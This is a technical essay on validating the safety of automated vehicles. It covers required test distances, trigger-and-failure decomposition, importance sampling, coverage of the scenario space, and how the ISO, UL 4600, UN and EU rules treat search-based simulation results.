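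A developer can plan from the start to allow one event, in which case the test distance is 4.7 million kilometres. But it must not wait for an event and then extend the test, because that gives a car whose event rate is exactly at the limit a second way to pass. If the developer plans for 3 million kilometres with no events but continues to 4.7 million after exactly one, the chance that such a car passes rises from 5% to 7.6%.

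The routes must also reflect the conditions in which customers will use the car, and the car must stay the same throughout. Three million kilometres driven with the old pedestrian detector are little evidence about the retrained one. For rarer harms, the required distance becomes impractical. A limit of one death per 200 million kilometres would require 600 million kilometres without a death. Betschinske and colleagues cite a draft ISO document that suggests about as much road testing for conditional automation, in which the driver need not watch the road, as for today's driver assistance. They point out that calculating the distance in the same way for higher levels of automation would make the test infeasible.

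### Why 40 collisions in 10,000 simulations are not a rate of 0.4%

Run one took far less effort than 3 million kilometres of driving, but the optimiser chose the simulations, so the share that ended in collisions (40 of 10,000) depends on the search algorithm as well as the car. If the optimiser had run another 10,000 simulations with dark clothes at dusk, it might have found 2,000 more collisions without any change to the car.

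*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) expresses a crash rate as a weighted sum, with scenario probabilities as the weights. It also proposes comparing highly automated cars by the volume of dangerous scenarios, without weights, and argues that the result is about the same. Even if that is right, estimating a volume requires tests spread over the whole scenario space, and the tests in run one were bunched together.

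The numbers can be very far apart. Suppose the car meets one crossing pedestrian per kilometre, and one crossing in 100,000 is a dusk emergency, in which someone in dark clothes steps out at dusk so late that only the emergency brake can prevent a collision. If the car fails in 40% of dusk emergencies, they cause four collisions per million crossings, or 0.0004%. The 0.4% from run one is a thousand times higher.

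The share of collisions could also have been lower than the true rate if the score had led the optimiser into a part of the scenario space where the car always stops. A developer therefore cannot treat 0.4% as a cautious upper limit on the true rate.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing scheme for independent assessors, with separate tests for competency and crash rate. The competency test uses cases chosen to cover a scenario, such as another car cutting in, at several levels of difficulty. The paper states that these cases are not used to estimate a crash rate.

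### Multiplying the trigger by the failure

The developer can get from run one to a rate by treating each cluster as a trigger and measuring two things about it:

failure rate = frequency of the trigger × probability of failure given the trigger.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, proposed this decomposition, and Annex C of ISO 21448 adopted it. In their example, a car drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to stop for stationary objects. If the car encounters less than one object per 100 kilometres and misses fewer than one in 1,000, it has less than one collision per 100,000 kilometres.

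The second figure needs care because the car gets several chances to detect an object as it approaches. If each chance had an independent 0.1% probability of a miss, three chances would all fail only once in a billion approaches. But whatever hides an object in one camera frame will often hide it in the next. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which the misses coincide, and counted only one chance.

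For the dusk cluster, the old car meets the trigger once per 100,000 kilometres and fails 40% of the time. That is four collisions per million kilometres, four times the accepted rate. If the repair reduces the failure probability to 1%, the collision rate falls to 0.1 per million kilometres.

| | Trigger met, per million km | Failure given the trigger | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
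| Before the repair | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| After the repair | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

The developer cannot estimate the 40% or the 1% from the search, because an optimiser looks for the worst cases within a cluster too. The developer needs a random sample of dusk emergencies, with the number of tests fixed in advance. For each test, it should draw the light, the coat, the walking speed and the moment of stepping out from their joint distribution in real dusk emergencies. If the car stops in all of 368 such tests, the probability of failure is below 1% with 97.5% confidence, since a car that fails 1% of the time would have only a 2.5% chance of passing them all.

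The result holds for the real car only if the simulator reproduces dark cloth at dusk well enough. The tests must also be chosen independently of what the car's sensors report, or they will leave out the pedestrians the car never detected.

The frequency of the trigger has to come from traffic data. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres and records ten dusk emergencies. The 97.5% upper limit on the true frequency is then about 18 per million kilometres. Multiplying 18 by the 1% probability of a collision in each emergency gives at most 0.18 collisions per million kilometres.

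Each of these two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum, 5%, so the product holds with at least 95% confidence. In general, limits with error probabilities α₁ and α₂ give a combined confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). If the two data sets are independent, the chance that at least one limit is wrong falls to α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂, which here is 4.94%, barely below 5%.

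This can save a lot of driving. Demonstrating a rate of at most one collision per million kilometres at 90% confidence would otherwise take 2.3 million kilometres of driving without a collision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculated that about 16,000 detection trials and 26,500 kilometres of road data could be enough for the same target. This assumes that objects and missed detections are both half as frequent as the limits the developer wants to prove, and even then the trials and the road data each have only an 80% chance of success.

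Road data is also easier to reuse than test results, because the developer can collect it with other vehicles. But Putze and colleagues' objection about dependence on the system applies to road data too. A dusk emergency occurs only when the ordinary driving software has failed to act in time, so a more cautious car will have fewer of them, and data from another manufacturer's fleet could be badly misleading.

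The biggest limitation is that the developer can do this only for known triggers. Putze and colleagues extend the decomposition to a sum over all known combinations of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. If some combinations overlap, the sum counts the overlap more than once, so it is an upper limit. They explicitly assume that the harm occurs only as a result of a combination the developer has identified.

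Suppose dusk, low sun and bicycles together contribute 0.25 collisions per million kilometres after the repair. Nobody knows that the car also fails to brake for one wheelchair user in ten. It meets a wheelchair user in an emergency once per 50,000 kilometres, so this failure adds two collisions per million kilometres and puts the car well over the limit. The developer would still calculate 0.25. Run two would also have missed the problem if the simulator contained no wheelchairs.

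Vaicenavicius and colleagues admit that for black-box systems, a "perfect storm" of unfortunate conditions may be impossible to prepare for except by brute-force testing. The failure-free distance does reflect unknown triggers, because they occur on the test drive as often as they will for customers. This is the main reason the long drive is more useful than its 3 million kilometres of mostly uneventful traffic would suggest.

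The decomposition is more conclusive when it shows that a car fails the criterion. If one known trigger alone leads to more collisions than the criterion allows, even with cautiously low estimates of both factors, the car fails regardless of which other triggers remain undiscovered.

### Weighting the tests

Importance sampling allows a tester to concentrate on dangerous scenarios and still estimate a failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic. The tester draws scenarios from another distribution, q(x), in which failures are more common, and corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

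P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here n is the number of tests, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise.

In the running example, one crossing in 100,000 is a dusk emergency. Suppose the tester makes half of 10,000 simulations dusk emergencies. Each dusk emergency then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If the old car collides in 2,000 of these 5,000 simulations and in none of the others, the estimate is 2,000 × 0.00002/10,000, which is four collisions per million crossings. The tester would need about 25 million simulations to get an estimate with a standard error of 10% by drawing crossings as they occur in traffic.

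The developer cannot apply these weights to run one afterwards, because the formula requires q(x), the probability with which the tester chose each scenario, and an optimiser that moves from one near miss to the next does not provide it. Run one can still help the developer design q(x), since it shows where failures are common, but the developer then has to draw new tests from it.

A good q(x) also has to give enough probability to scenarios where failures are not expected. In the example, an ordinary crossing has a weight of about 2, so a single collision in one would raise the estimate from four per million to about 204. An underestimate is more likely. If the car also failed in ten ordinary crossings per million, the 5,000 ordinary simulations would have a 95% chance of containing no collision, which would leave the estimate at four per million when the true rate is 14.

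Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, quote the statistician Art Owen on importance sampling: "It is the hardest variance reduction method to use well." They describe two common problems. When failures are extremely rare, the first samples may contain none, which leaves an algorithm no data from which to learn a good q(x). And if q(x) is too narrow, a few failures in its tails have weights so large that the estimate's variance is infinite. For normally distributed parameters, they prevent infinite variance by keeping the variance of every component of q(x) above half that of the original distribution. They add that a finite variance can still be too large for the estimate to be useful.

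The method gets harder as the number of parameters grows, because each test's weight is a product of one factor per parameter. Suppose q(x) also shifts some normally distributed parameters unrelated to the failure, each by half a standard deviation. With two such parameters, 10,000 tests are worth about as much as 6,100 without the shift. With four, they are worth about 3,700, and with 40, less than one.

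Lorek and colleagues found that existing methods often became unstable or failed with many parameters or several separate failure regions. A simulated crossing with weather, street layout and several road users can easily have 40 parameters.

Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by changing the simulated traffic as little as possible. Its many vehicles normally behave as human drivers do. At each critical moment, the simulator picks the one vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The others keep their natural behaviour, so their factors in the weight are 1.

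The resulting rate still depends on how well the simulated traffic represents real traffic. To get realistic crashes, Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, then adjusted the error rates until the mix of crash types matched accident statistics.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and reports 0.00301 crashes per mile. That is about one every 330 miles, or roughly 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers. The system also passed only six of the 14 competency tests. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that the crash-rate test took about 3,500 episodes and 936 hours on several cloud servers.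 This shows that importance sampling can work for a complete driving system. But a car with about one collision per million kilometres would be much harder to measure, because its crashes are far rarer than one every 330 miles.

A tester who knows the original distribution exactly can estimate the probability of much rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models produce certain rare outputs by chance. They altered the model's weights to make the output more common, then corrected for the change. They tested this on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. A language model assigns a probability p(x) to each output it writes, but nobody has a comparable formula for pedestrian behavior.

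### Ten ways to shorten the road test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing for a braking system without lowering the standard of safety. They rated ten approaches on whether the effect can be quantified, how well the validity of the result holds up, how ready the approach is for use, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They stress that the ratings are subjective. In the table below, a plus is always favourable, a zero neutral and a minus unfavourable. A range means the rating depends on how the developer applies the approach.

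| Approach | Quantifiable effect | Validity | Readiness | Works on a black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving a limit on behaviour from the limit on harm | + | 0 to + | + | + |
| Splitting behaviour into trigger and failure | + | 0 to + | 0 to + | − to + |
| Crediting redundant, independent components | + | 0 | + | − |
| Accepting lower confidence or safety factors | + | − | + | + |
| Sequential testing | + | 0 | + | + |
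| Bayesian statistics | + | − to + | − to + | + |
| High-yield routes | − to + | − | − | 0 to + |
| Extreme value analysis | + | − to + | 0 | − to + |
| Replaying recorded drives | + | 0 | − | − |
| Scenario-based testing | 0 to + | 0 | 0 | − to + |

Some of these change only the statistics. Sequential testing lets the developer evaluate the results continuously and stop when they are clear enough, which avoids the problem of extending a failed test. It rarely shortens the drive for a car that has no events. Bayesian statistics starts from an assumption about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. With a flat starting assumption, the required failure-free distance is the same 3 million kilometres. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, reduces it to 1.9 million, although the car and the evidence are identical. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian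 statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test.

Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate how often collisions occur, much as a search uses them to find collisions. Studies of ordinary driving produced estimates consistent with accident statistics, and they needed much less data than a failure-free test would. But the estimate depends heavily on how one measures a near miss, and the mathematics has to suit that measure.

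High-yield routes are the closest equivalent to a steered search on real roads. The developer sends test cars where failures seem more likely, for example to streets with many pedestrians and a low evening sun. Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that calculates how much this reduces the driving needed. Importance sampling could in principle correct the results, but it would require describing routes by their geometry, weather and traffic, and knowing how common each combination is. Developers may also confuse correlation with cause. If a car failed three times on one street because of roadworks that have since ended, more driving there will reveal little. The safest way to reduce the driving is to leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive.

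Scenario-based testing, which includes run one, gets middling ratings. Its results don't convert directly into kilometres, so the developer has to know how often each scenario occurs and show that the scenarios cover at least as much as a road test would. Coverage can be measured, but Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold for how much is enough. Developers also tend to assume that a car that passes at 40 and 45 km/h will pass at 42, which is not always true. Simulated scenarios add the question of whether the simulator is accurate. Testing a real car on a track avoids that question, but the surroundings are much simpler than a city.

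According to the review, none of the ten approaches can fully replace road testing, and none is both broadly accepted and fully worked out. Some can be combined, for example by replaying recorded drives from high-yield routes and measuring triggers and failures separately. Betschinske and colleagues expect some road testing to remain even if researchers solve the open problems of scenario-based testing, because developers need data from real traffic to check for scenarios they have missed.

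## Coverage of the scenario space in scenario-based testing standards

A developer who wants to replace some road driving with scenario-based tests has to show that the scenarios cover enough of the situations the car will encounter. Coverage is the share of a defined scenario space that a set of tests has exercised, according to a stated measure. Engineers use the term for three different spaces, and the same 10,000 simulations can cover close to 0% of one and 100% of another.

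### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses the road from the right in front of the car". A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h, a walking speed of 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, and light from dusk to noon. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and only this kind can run in a simulator. *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage* (Hungar, 2021) describes a finite number of logical scenarios, from which testers derive concrete test cases by setting the parameters.

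The level matters because a percentage needs a finite total. There are practically endless concrete scenarios, since changing the car's speed from 40 to 40.1 km/h creates a new one. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, adopts an earlier proposal that a coverage measure should give a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of simulations does not meet these criteria. Neither does the number of failures found, such as 40 collisions, because nobody knows how many there are in total.

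Coverage of the ODD's categories measures whether the tests include every kind of situation in which the car may drive. Run one used a single functional scenario, so it scores very low on this measure. Coverage of a parameter range measures how thoroughly the tests fill the ranges of one logical scenario. Coverage of real traffic concerns the list of categories itself, which may lack situations that occur on real roads. Running more simulations cannot show whether any are missing, because a simulator contains only what its programmers put in.

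A score for a parameter range depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the range. Suppose run one varied five parameters and the developer splits each range into ten parts, giving 100,000 cells. If the 10,000 tests had been random, they would have reached about 9.5% of the cells. An optimiser that keeps returning to dusk might reach 1%. With four parts per range there are only 1,024 cells, and the same 10,000 random tests would almost certainly reach them all, raising coverage from 9.5% to 100%.

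A weaker measure requires only that every pair of values occur together in at least one test. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, modelled highway driving for an adaptive cruise control with 197 features, each a single thing that a scenario can contain. The features allow 152 trillion concrete scenarios, even with three values each for quantities such as speed and rain. Their suite for covering all pairs had 80 scenarios.

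The pairwise suites were tested on 62 versions of the cruise control, each with one deliberate error. They caught more of the faulty versions than suites of seven scenarios that included each feature once. Random suites of 80 scenarios caught about as many at the median, but the number varied more from suite to suite, so pairwise coverage made the result more dependable.

### Counting categories and tags

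De Gelder and colleagues measured coverage of the ODD's categories on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and sorted what happened around it into ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in. They also attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

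coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over all 180 combinations of tag and category. Each combination contributes at most n, so thousands of ordinary scenarios cannot make up for a missing rare one.

When each combination had to occur at least n = 10 times, coverage was 100%, because even the rarest occurred 12 times. For n = 100, nine combinations occurred too few times, and coverage calculated from the published counts was about 97%. A developer can use these counts to see which combinations need more data. Most of the nine involved the automated car changing lanes while another vehicle was beside it or was also changing lanes.

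This formula cannot reveal a missing category, so de Gelder and colleagues also calculated the share of recorded moments to which at least one category applied, which was about 75%. In the remaining moments, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list, or there was no other vehicle. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the share to 100%, but the researchers point out that two categories as vague as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would do the same. Software that wrongly detects scenarios also raises the share.

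Another measure is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It reached 100% for vehicles within ten metres ahead in the same lane but dropped substantially once it included the neighbouring lanes. Vehicles two lanes away had no part in any category. The developer can decide whether these vehicles matter, for example because one of them could move across two lanes at once.

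All these measures depend on what the recording contains. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which is whether the data include all relevant details. If a recording of pedestrian crossings omits coat colour, a developer could reach 100% coverage without learning that some pedestrians wear dark coats.

### The chance that a scenario type is still undiscovered

Testers can also estimate from traffic data whether their list of scenario types is complete. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) adapts the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set at least once. Here the items are scenario types, and each recorded scenario is one draw.

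The tester sorts the recorded scenarios into types and calculates how common each type is. The tester then adds an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, p, and scales down the other probabilities so that they all sum to one. A computer draws scenarios from this distribution until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. These runs give S, the number of samples needed for every type to appear with a chosen probability, such as 99%. If the real data set has more than S samples and contains no type outside the list, the tester treats the list as complete for types with a probability of at least p.

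For an invented highway with 45 known types, Hauer and colleagues calculated these values of S:

| Probability of the undiscovered type | Samples needed, 95% | Samples needed, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,001 | 4,594 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,312 | 46,561 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 333,595 | 512,982 |

With 50,000 samples, the tester could stop looking for scenario types that make up at least one in 10,000 scenarios, but would need about 500,000 samples to do the same for types that make up one in 100,000.

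The study compared this highway with one that had only 15 known types and found that the number of known types hardly matters. When the imaginary type is much rarer than the rest, the collector has nearly always seen all the others before it appears, so the simulation comes close to the formula for the failure-free distance, S = −ln(α)/p, where α is 0.01 for 99%. For p = 1/10,000, the formula gives 46,052 samples. The last row of the table is about 11% above the formula, but the study's results for city traffic match it, so the difference may come from rounding.

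Hauer and colleagues conclude from such a result that, "with a probability of 99%", no undiscovered type of that frequency exists. This is slightly too strong, for the reason that applied to the failure-free drive. The 99% is the chance that the tester would have seen such a type if it existed.

The threshold also applies to each type separately. Suppose 1,000 types are still undiscovered, each with a probability of one in a million. Each is far below the threshold of one in 10,000, so the check can pass even though together they make up one scenario in 1,000. A dusk emergency that occurs at one crossing in 100,000 would also be below the threshold.

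Hauer and colleagues name further limits. The method assumes that samples are independent, but successive moments of one drive are not. It can indicate that a tester needs more data, but more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in the mountains. Choosing p in advance is difficult. If software sorts the scenarios into types, the number of types depends on how the software measures similarity.

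Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues examined that last difficulty in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) by having a neural network sort highD into different numbers of categories. They describe a trade-off between the quality of the categories and the data needed to call them complete. A developer who uses one broad category for all pedestrian crossings will fill it on the first day of recording. Separate categories for dusk, dark coats and bicycles describe the car's surroundings in much more detail, but some will be so rare that years of data may not fill them.

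### From "covered" to "few unknowns remain"

A developer who reports high coverage usually wants the reader to conclude that few unknown hazardous scenarios remain. The argument needs five premises:

1. The categories include nearly every kind of situation the car will meet.
2. The parameters include everything that affects whether the car fails.
3. The car behaves similarly in neighbouring concrete scenarios, so a test is evidence about untested scenarios near it.
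4. If the real car would fail in a scenario, the test shows a failure.
5. The developer has repaired every failure found and has not created new ones.

The coupon-collector check supports the premise about categories, within the limits just described, but neither it nor any measure of how well the tests fill the chosen ranges supports the premise about parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, likewise found that when studies group scenarios by similarity, their claims of coverage hold only if the numerical features that describe each scenario are complete.

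EU rules provide an example of missing parameters. The French government's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* notes that the scenarios in the EU regulation mostly involve two parties, the automated car and one other road user. It proposes adding others, such as vehicles that block the view. A developer could test every cell of a crossing scenario with one car and one pedestrian and still never test someone stepping out from behind a parked van. If the car reacts badly to half-hidden people, 100% coverage of that logical scenario is very weak evidence that the car is safe at crossings.

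The assumption that a car behaves similarly in neighbouring scenarios can be wrong. Birkemeyer and Schaefer first had experts divide quantities such as speed and rain into classes within which they expected the cruise control to behave alike. When the researchers instead drew random values from the full ranges, small test suites caught more of the faulty versions. With 80 scenarios, the two methods gave similar results.

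Whether a test reveals a failure depends on the simulator and the score. The score in run two would not detect unnecessary braking, so even high coverage of crossings in that run is no evidence about whether the system has that fault.

The final premise is difficult because a repair can change what the old tests exercise. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. The developer makes the next version more cautious, and in the same test it does not change lanes, so the test no longer contains the manoeuvre it was meant to check. In a later article, Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to purely random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases. A developer should therefore measure coverage again after a repair, based on what the car actually did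 in the tests.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is about the number of remaining hazardous scenarios, not the residual risk.

One credible simulated collision is enough to show that the car has a weakness, whether the search visited 1% of the cells or all of them. Suppose the car fails in only three of the 100,000 cells, all involving a pedestrian with a bicycle. Random testing with 10,000 simulations would have a 74% chance of missing all three. An optimiser could do much better if near misses around those collisions led it to them. Its coverage is low because it concentrates its simulations where failures seem likely.

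The low coverage limits what the developer can conclude about the rest of the scenario space. As a compromise, Birkemeyer and Schaefer suggest that the tester first choose the discrete elements of each scenario, such as the road type and the other road users, so that every pair of options occurs. The tester then varies the continuous values, possibly with an optimiser. Dividing each range into smaller ones and searching within each makes the optimiser test scenarios at noon as well as at dusk, for example.

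Hauer and colleagues also see the methods as stages. The developer checks the list of types against traffic data, then runs a search for extreme cases within each type. They leave open how many tests each type needs.

### What the ISO series asks of a scenario set

The ISO 3450x series covers test scenarios for automated driving. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary, ISO 34503 (2023) gives a way to describe an ODD, and ISO 34504 (2024) sorts scenarios into categories. De Gelder and colleagues suggest taking tags from ISO 34504. None of these three standards is mainly about how to weigh test results, so ISO 34502 and ISO 34505 matter more here.

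ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, sets out a scenario-based process for evaluating safety. It was published in November 2022 and is still in its first edition. It applies to limited-access highways, so the city-centre car is outside its scope, though the car's developer can borrow its methods. Developers must apply it together with ISO 21448.

One of its two main tasks is to choose representative test scenarios, so that the developer can argue for "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". The purpose is to find unknown hazardous scenarios. For this task, the standard refers to an annex on constrained random testing, in which the tester draws scenarios at random within set limits. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. Run one was not constrained random testing, and its tests were not representative, so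 it could not fulfil this task by itself.

A search can still supplement the process. ISO describes varying the properties of known hazardous scenarios to explore unknown ones, which is close to what an optimiser does after a near miss. Parameter variation and criticality analysis also appear in the annex titles, but optimisation does not.

The word "critical" can cause confusion because ISO 34502 and search-based testing use it differently. In ISO 34502, a critical scenario has at least one risk factor, something that makes harm more likely or more severe. A crossing at dusk is critical in this sense even if the car stops with three metres to spare. In search-based testing, "critical" usually refers to a low score for a particular car. A search-based method for generating critical scenarios may therefore produce something quite different from the catalogue that ISO 34502 describes.

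ISO 34505 covers how to evaluate scenarios and convert them into test cases, which include the expected result. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, was published on 30 June 2025 and is identical to the ISO text. According to BSI, the standard applies to automated driving systems at level 3 and above, and includes criteria such as a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, and coverage of the requirements and the operational domain.

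Its scope also includes "the optimization of sets of prioritized test cases". This seems to mean choosing a good set from existing test cases, whereas a failure search uses an optimiser to create new ones. The developer could add the 40 collisions from run one to such a set and rate them as highly critical, but would need traffic data to estimate their frequency. They would add very little coverage because they fall into three clusters.

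ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is a technical specification for the safety of automated driving as a whole. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* quotes a suggestion from its draft that level 3 needs about as much road testing as today's driver assistance. Simulated collisions cannot count towards that road testing, but they could help the developer decide what to watch for on the road.

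### UN and EU rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are set out in two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The parties to its treaty have six months from the UN's notice of 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

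The rules require a safety case and credible testing, which can include validated simulation. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and on-road monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers can therefore use failure searches, but the rules set no threshold for the results.

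In April 2026, the European Commission's accompanying *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) similarly proposed judging coverage by four items and how they depend on each other: the operating environment, the car's behavioural competencies, the scenario categories and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, no single item is enough to document coverage. Run one would contribute a little to each of the first three, but even covering its parameter ranges completely would leave most of what the four items cover untested.

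Another European Commission proposal covers tests of the fall-back response, meaning what the system does when it cannot continue normally. It encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and the number they used, but removes references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Assessors would have to judge the explanation without common criteria.

Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. A further European Commission proposal lets them use the claims in the safety case to choose scenarios, and allows virtual tests. The developer's log of collisions and near misses would be an obvious source of scenarios. If the repaired car passes tests based on that log, the assessor has evidence about the repairs but not about the wider coverage claim.

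These rules are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists a British paper from September 2026 that identifies requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provisions. Plans for the next phase include further work on safety cases and generating evidence.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, requires documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios" and throughout its lifetime. The guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on scenario generation and coverage. As with the UN rules, a search can find a relevant scenario in which the risk is unreasonable, but the rest of the safety case is needed to show that the risk is reasonable in every relevant scenario.

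### Foreseeable and preventable

ISO 34502 also limits which failures found in testing count against a car. Engineers summarise the limit as "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". "Foreseeable" restricts the scenario space to risk factors that a developer could reasonably expect. For example, Hauer and colleagues mention that kangaroos can challenge a driving system. A developer could reasonably expect a kangaroo on the road in Australia, but hardly in Munich.

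The "preventable" part comes from how a developer may state a safety test objective, the safety property that the tests should show. ISO gives the example of a system that can prevent any accident that, according to a reference model, "a competent and careful human driver" could prevent. A search suits such an objective well because one preventable collision refutes it, but a search that finds none cannot establish it, since the objective covers every scenario.

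Suppose a search finds a collision in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. A careful driver who responds in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 20 metres to stop, and so would also have hit the pedestrian. Under the reference model, the collision was not preventable and doesn't count against the car.

That seems too generous if the car responds in 0.2 seconds, because it then needs only 11 metres to stop. It should have stopped, and its failure to do so probably reveals a functional insufficiency. The developer should investigate the failure whether or not the car passes the test under the rule.

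The verdict also depends on what the model driver does before the pedestrian appears. A careful driver might slow to 30 km/h beside a row of parked vans and would then need only 13.3 metres to stop. Against that reference, the same collision was preventable and counts. Developers and assessors should therefore agree on the reference model before the search. Otherwise the developer could exclude awkward collisions by choosing a less attentive driver.

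At eight metres, neither a human driver nor the car could avoid the collision. But the car could brake to about 23 km/h before impact, while the human would still be reacting and would hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h. If the log shows that the car also hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h, the car may never have detected them. A filter that keeps only preventable collisions would discard this one, along with the evidence of a missed detection.

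The limit is less absolute than its name suggests, because ISO 34502 also lets developers state a test objective as a maximum rate of some undesired behaviour. If a developer limits the rate of pedestrian collisions, every such collision counts, including those no human could have prevented.

There is also disagreement about which scenarios to test. DGITM (2022), part of the French transport ministry, described plans for a UN scenario catalogue and wrote that its scenarios should not be limited to those that are avoidable and reasonably foreseeable. A developer can follow this advice and still use a human driver as the benchmark for passing. The developer would run the search without that limit, then replay each collision with the reference driver and record whether that driver would have avoided it, and at what speed the automated vehicle and the reference driver each hit the pedestrian.

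## Supporting and refuting a claim under UL 4600

UL 4600 covers the argument a developer builds on test results, while the scenario-based standards mostly cover which tests to run. UL 4600 is therefore the more natural place to look for rules on how much a search should count as evidence.

### Requirements, prompts and pitfalls

Under each requirement, UL 4600 lists topics called prompts. Mobility Engineering reported that the first edition grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The higher the grade, the less freedom developers have to leave the topic out. The standard also lists pitfalls, known mistakes that developers can check for in their own arguments.

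UL (2023) says the lists in the third edition are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever matters for their vehicle and its ODD. It also says the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient for an acceptable safety case, so a developer could address every prompt and still have a bad argument.

Several topics in the third edition's scope bear on search results. One is the effect of imprecise, inaccurate or incomplete simulation models, such as a simulator that renders dark cloth too dark. Another is the effect of incomplete or biased data, explicitly including test data. The 10,000 tests in run two are biased in this sense because an optimiser picked them. The scope also includes tool qualification, showing that the development tools work well enough to rely on. In a failure search, these tools include the optimiser and the code that checks each run for a collision.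 If that code did not count contact with a pushed bicycle, run one could have logged its three bicycle collisions as passes.

The scope also includes edge cases, such as UL's examples of a field full of cows and hay bales that serves as an overflow car park, and a crowd at a fire with hoses across the street. A developer may exclude such situations from the ODD, but must then argue that excluding them creates no unacceptable risk. For a car that is not meant to drive in snow, UL suggests arguing that it can stop safely in its lane if unforecast snow falls, and showing that this will happen rarely enough. If a search found a collision in snow, that would be evidence against the claim that the car can stop safely.

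The scope of UL 4600 does not assign a weight to any kind of evidence. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable even though the simulator is imperfect and the tests are biased, and how much 10,000 simulations count depends on that argument. Outsiders may never see the argument, because the developer can keep the contents of the safety case private, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The FAQ says the assessment report states how far the developer has met the requirements but does not include those contents.

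The voting version that UL released in 2019 does not fully match the current text. UL's list of changes in the second edition includes revised requirements for safety cases, hazards and risks, assessment, sensors and object tracking. The third edition added requirements for the safety case after an incident, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. The second edition's list does not mention simulation or tool qualification, so the voting version is probably closer to the later text on those topics than on assessment.

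### One collision against 10,000 passes

Even 10,000 simulations without a collision cannot prove the claim that the car stops for every crossing pedestrian it could have stopped for, though a single collision can refute it.

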